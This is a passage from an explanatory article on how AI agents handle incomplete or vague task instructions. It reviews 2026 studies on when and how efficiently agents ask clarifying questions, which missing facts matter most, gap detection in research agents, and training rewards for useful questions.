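| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

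The drop from 100% overstates how much an ordinary gap lowers success, because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had all solved, and chose half of the incomplete versions because agents had failed them. Counting the best of three attempts understates the effect. An agent that guesses afresh each time among three equally likely readings has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of being right at least once. A principal who gets only one attempt would see a success rate of 33%.

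The gains from asking are more informative because they come from the same incomplete tasks. Opus 4.5 gained 13 points with one piece missing and 42 with two. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more to contribute when more was missing. For four of the five models, success was lowest when a constraint was missing, at 31% to 37%. Missing context reduced success much less, though only about 12 tasks tested it.

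These results don't show whether agents notice gaps unprompted, because the agents that could ask questions were also warned that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers.

### Why a vague phrase can be worse than a gap

Pu and colleagues also compared ways of hiding a fact, using 233 candidate tasks from a simulated office with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. The agent solved 29.6% of the tasks when they deleted the fact, 27.5% when they replaced it with a generic phrase, and only 19.2% when they used a vague reference such as "the file".

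In one task, the agent has to colour the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue, and the instructions include the exact colour code. In the version with the code deleted, the instruction is just to change the background colour, and it is fairly obvious that a colour is missing. In the vague version, the instruction is to use "a specific shade of blue". Any blue seems to satisfy that, so the agent can pick one and carry on.

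Pu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that vague references often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion may let them recognise what is missing. The success rates fit that explanation but don't prove it, since they don't show how often the agent noticed each kind of gap. Still, a principal who hasn't settled a detail would do better to write "Colour: not decided, ask me" than "use a suitable colour".

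### Too many questions and too few

To compare how efficiently agents ask, Pu and colleagues divided each model's gain in success by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, with 300 runs per model, the results were:

| Model | Solved without asking | Solved with asking | Questions asked | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | About 480 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | About 210 | 0.15 |
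| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 186 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | About 160 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | About 140 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than two and a half times as many questions. If each question takes five minutes of someone's time, GPT-5.2 needed about 75 minutes of human time per extra task solved and Sonnet 4.5 needed about 29.

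An agent that rarely asks questions can also have a high gain per question. In the simulated office, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24, but asked in only 18% of runs. Its success rate rose by 4.8 points, less than GPT-5.2's 6.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair software, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A principal therefore needs to look at both total gain and gain per question.

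Later questions also tend to be worth less than earlier ones. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 different things about how available its user was, and measured partial progress on the tasks:

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions | Gain in partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
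| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting beside the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions added only 2.3. The agent also adjusted to the task, averaging 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy one. One sentence about availability therefore seems to be an easy way for a principal to influence how often an agent asks.

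Pu and colleagues also had a model judge the questions. It found fault with the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the runs that included any. Across the models, the most common complaint was that one message contained several questions. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because a single message interrupts the user only once, and numbering the questions would make them easier to answer. Asking about the wrong things is more serious. The judge found too few questions about the missing information in 26% of all runs that included questions, and in 48% of those that failed.

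### Which facts a software agent needs most

Some missing facts matter more than others. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured this for software repair by studying 112 real bug reports that experts had rated as badly underspecified and sorting the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote a larger set of reports, leaving out some of those categories. An agent using Seed OSS 36B, an open model from 2025, attempted the tasks in 700 of the rewritten reports. It solved 43.8% of the tasks with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

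To compare the categories, the researchers trained a program to predict success from what each report contained, then calculated each category's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of one contributor's share of a result. This value is the change in the prediction when the category is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the categories.

Error information, such as a message showing where the program crashed, had the largest average influence, at 0.183. Details about how to write the repair came next, at 0.098. Expected behaviour, the category closest to an abstract statement of the goal, had 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the order as a trend, not an established ranking. The averages measure how much a category moved the prediction in either direction, so a high value doesn't mean the category helped.

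It is unclear whether people usually leave out the most useful facts. A table in the paper shows error information missing from 65% of the underspecified reports and expected behaviour missing from 33%, but the text swaps the two figures.

Goal writers should therefore attach concrete evidence of the problem. The checkout goal, for example, could include a record of where the slowest requests spend their time. Smékal's experiment also supports this, since the raw output of failing tests was often the cheapest task description.

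The threshold is still necessary. Hidden tests checked each repair for the expected behaviour, even when the agent couldn't read what that behaviour was. A principal without such tests must state the standard in the goal.

Pu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 solved 64% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with goal information missing, 82% with a constraint missing and 91% with an input missing. This seems to conflict with the other study, but the two may be closer than their labels suggest, because Pu and colleagues' "goal" category includes the particular fault to repair, which overlaps with error information.

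Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that as the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of the questions. Someone who reports a bug can usually share an error message or run a test command, but probably can't say in what order the program's internal components ran.

They used these findings to train a small model, Qwen3 8B, to write questions. It earned rewards for avoiding facts already in the report, varying its questions, asking what the user could answer, and choosing the more influential categories. The table shows how the same repair agent did on 250 incomplete reports with different question-writers:

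| Who wrote the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, but it needed about 40% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions.

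### Noticing a gap without a warning

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web and academic papers over many steps and then write a long report with citations. They didn't warn the agents that anything might be missing.

The researchers first collected 176 cases in which three junior scientists had added information to a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 45% of them, the first version lacked a scope, such as a period or place. In 37% it lacked a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison. The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and sorted the agents' responses into three groups. An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and continue, or answer without any sign of having noticed the gap. The table shows two of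 the three benchmarks, with every applicable kind of information removed:

| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 13% | 33% | 55% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 13% | 87% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1% | 51% | 48% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1% | 6% | 93% |
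| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2% | 18% | 80% |

GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, is the newest of the three. The other two are smaller models trained specifically for research. Later models may do better.

The answers became much less useful to the person who had the original question. On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4's score for covering what that person wanted fell from 0.61 to 0.22, and Tongyi's fell from 0.84 to 0.33. If the averages include runs that stopped to ask a question, they slightly understate GPT-5.4's performance, because nobody was there to reply.

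Yet how well the citations supported the claims did not change significantly. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation was removed from the question, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader could check the sources and find them sound even though the answer addressed the wrong question.

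The label "unaware" is sometimes too harsh. Another question was how methotrexate treats moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. With "moderate-to-severe" removed, the question is still complete, and DR Tulu's answer got full marks. Pu and colleagues would have filtered out many such cases as new tasks. Wen and colleagues apparently didn't, so the agents probably missed fewer real gaps than the table suggests.

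In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from unaware agents. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing, so this result doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Also, nobody in this test was there to correct a wrong assumption.

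The contrast with Pu and colleagues' results suggests that a warning helps. GPT-5.2 asked in most of its runs when told that information might be missing, while GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of its runs without such a warning. The models and tasks differed, so the warning may explain only part of the gap. But a principal can add "This request may be incomplete, so tell me what is missing before you start" with almost no effort.

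The search log may also help. When questions were incomplete, more of the agents' search words came from neither the question nor anything they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues propose using this as a sign that an agent is filling gaps from what it learned in training.

### Scoring the request before acting

Changing the prompt can also make an agent check for gaps. Matsnev's method, which separates doubt about the request from doubt about the next action, repeats these steps throughout a task:

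1. Before choosing an action, the model scores the request. A score of 0 means that the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 that at least one detail is open, and 1 that critical details are missing. It also explains its score.
2. It proposes an action with a confidence figure, but asks for clarification instead if the request scored 0.5 or more.
3. The scores and explanations go into the history, so the model can use them at later steps.

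Scoring the request before acting gives the model a chance to notice a missing detail. Matsnev tested this method on GPT-5.1, GLM-4.7 and three other models, using simulated household chores and online shopping. Half the tasks lacked a detail, such as where to put a mug or what colour of item to buy.

The main result uses the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's requests for clarification that came on incomplete tasks. Recall, R, is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. Then

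F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, which is 73% higher than with a prompt for only one confidence figure. But an agent that asked for clarification on every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The average F1 for shopping was 0.46, well below that.

Accuracy, the share of all tasks on which the agent made the right choice about asking, is more revealing because it penalises constant questions. It averaged 68% for the household tasks and 49% for shopping, about the same as tossing a coin. Shopping results varied widely between models. GLM-4.7 asked on 83% of the incomplete tasks and made the right choice on 72% of all tasks, while GPT-5.1 asked on only 11% of the incomplete ones. A principal would need to test the prompt on the particular model and kind of work before relying on it.

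The extra scoring may reduce the success rate. Across all the tests, success was 28.6% with the simplest prompt and 27.0% with Matsnev's. A difference this small could easily be chance, though Matsnev did find runs in which the model spent most of its reasoning debating whether the goal was complete.

### Rewarding questions by what the answer adds

Training can teach an agent what to ask as well as when. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a reward called counterfactual information gain. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", a tax figure, but the table lists amounts for both 2018 and 2019. Training works like this:

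1. The model answers at once or asks up to three questions. A second model, GPT-4o, plays the user and knows which year the user meant.
2. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it would be to give the correct answer.
3. The frozen copy repeats the calculation with the reply removed and the rest of the conversation unchanged.
4. The question earns a reward based on the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.
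5. At the end, the model earns a reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty for its decision about whether to ask.

The information gain in step 4 is

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If "Which period are you asking about?" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. Training multiplies this gain by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.33. If the agent asks for "more context" and the user just repeats their original question, the probability barely changes and the reward is close to zero.

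This reward can't teach a model to start asking questions, because a run without questions has no replies to measure. The bonus in step 5 does that. It adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. The model gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables. After ordinary training on examples, the model never asked for clarification and its answer score was 0.581. Their method raised the score to 0.795, and the model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Because only about 16% of the questions were ambiguous, around three fifths of its requests were unnecessary.

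Removing each reward in turn showed what it contributed:

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| No bonus for deciding when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

Freezing the copy of the model that scores the questions seems to matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues let the model in training do the scoring, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of the ambiguous questions. With that setup, a question's reward depends on how the model has changed as well as on the reply. Deng and colleagues also used the model in training to score its own questions, which might partly explain their smaller gains, though their tasks were very different too.

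Li and colleagues report one training run per version, on small models, and their method needs examples that people have already labelled as ambiguous or clear. Their results are good evidence that models can learn to ask selectively, but weak evidence about how much a current large model would gain.

### When the user doesn't know the answer

The simulated users in these studies are much easier to deal with than most people. Pu and colleagues' user is a language model that has the complete instructions and a list of what was removed. It replies immediately, however many questions the agent asks. In Matsnev's tests, any request for clarification on an incomplete task reveals the whole goal, so the agent doesn't have to write a good question.

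A real principal may not know the answers to an agent's questions. Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas by asking questions. If the principal could answer only 60% of them, and the agent did no better on the rest than it did without asking, the gain would shrink to about 19 points. Wrong answers would reduce it further.

People often leave out a fact because they don't know it. Some of the scientists in Wen and colleagues' study may not have known the right technical term until they read the first answer. Asking such a user "Which term do you mean?" won't help, but an agent could search briefly and then offer a choice between two plainly described options. In other cases, the user hasn't decided yet, and asking helps because it makes them decide.

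Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. In the software study, the simulated user knew only what was in the original bug report and could answer just 37% of the questions from GPT-5 or the trained model. A real person could have run the program again, taken a screenshot or asked a colleague.

A principal can run a small test of whether an agent recognises an unclear goal, using 20 finished tasks. The principal deletes one deciding fact from ten of them, leaves the other ten complete, and gives all 20 to the agent. Someone who didn't prepare the tasks answers the agent's questions, and may reply "I don't know". If the agent asks about eight of the incomplete tasks and three of the complete ones, it has made the right choice in 15 of the 20 cases.

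Twenty tasks are too few to measure precisely how often an agent notices a gap, but they are enough to identify an agent that hardly ever does. An agent that notices half of all gaps would miss ten in a row in only about one in a thousand such tests.
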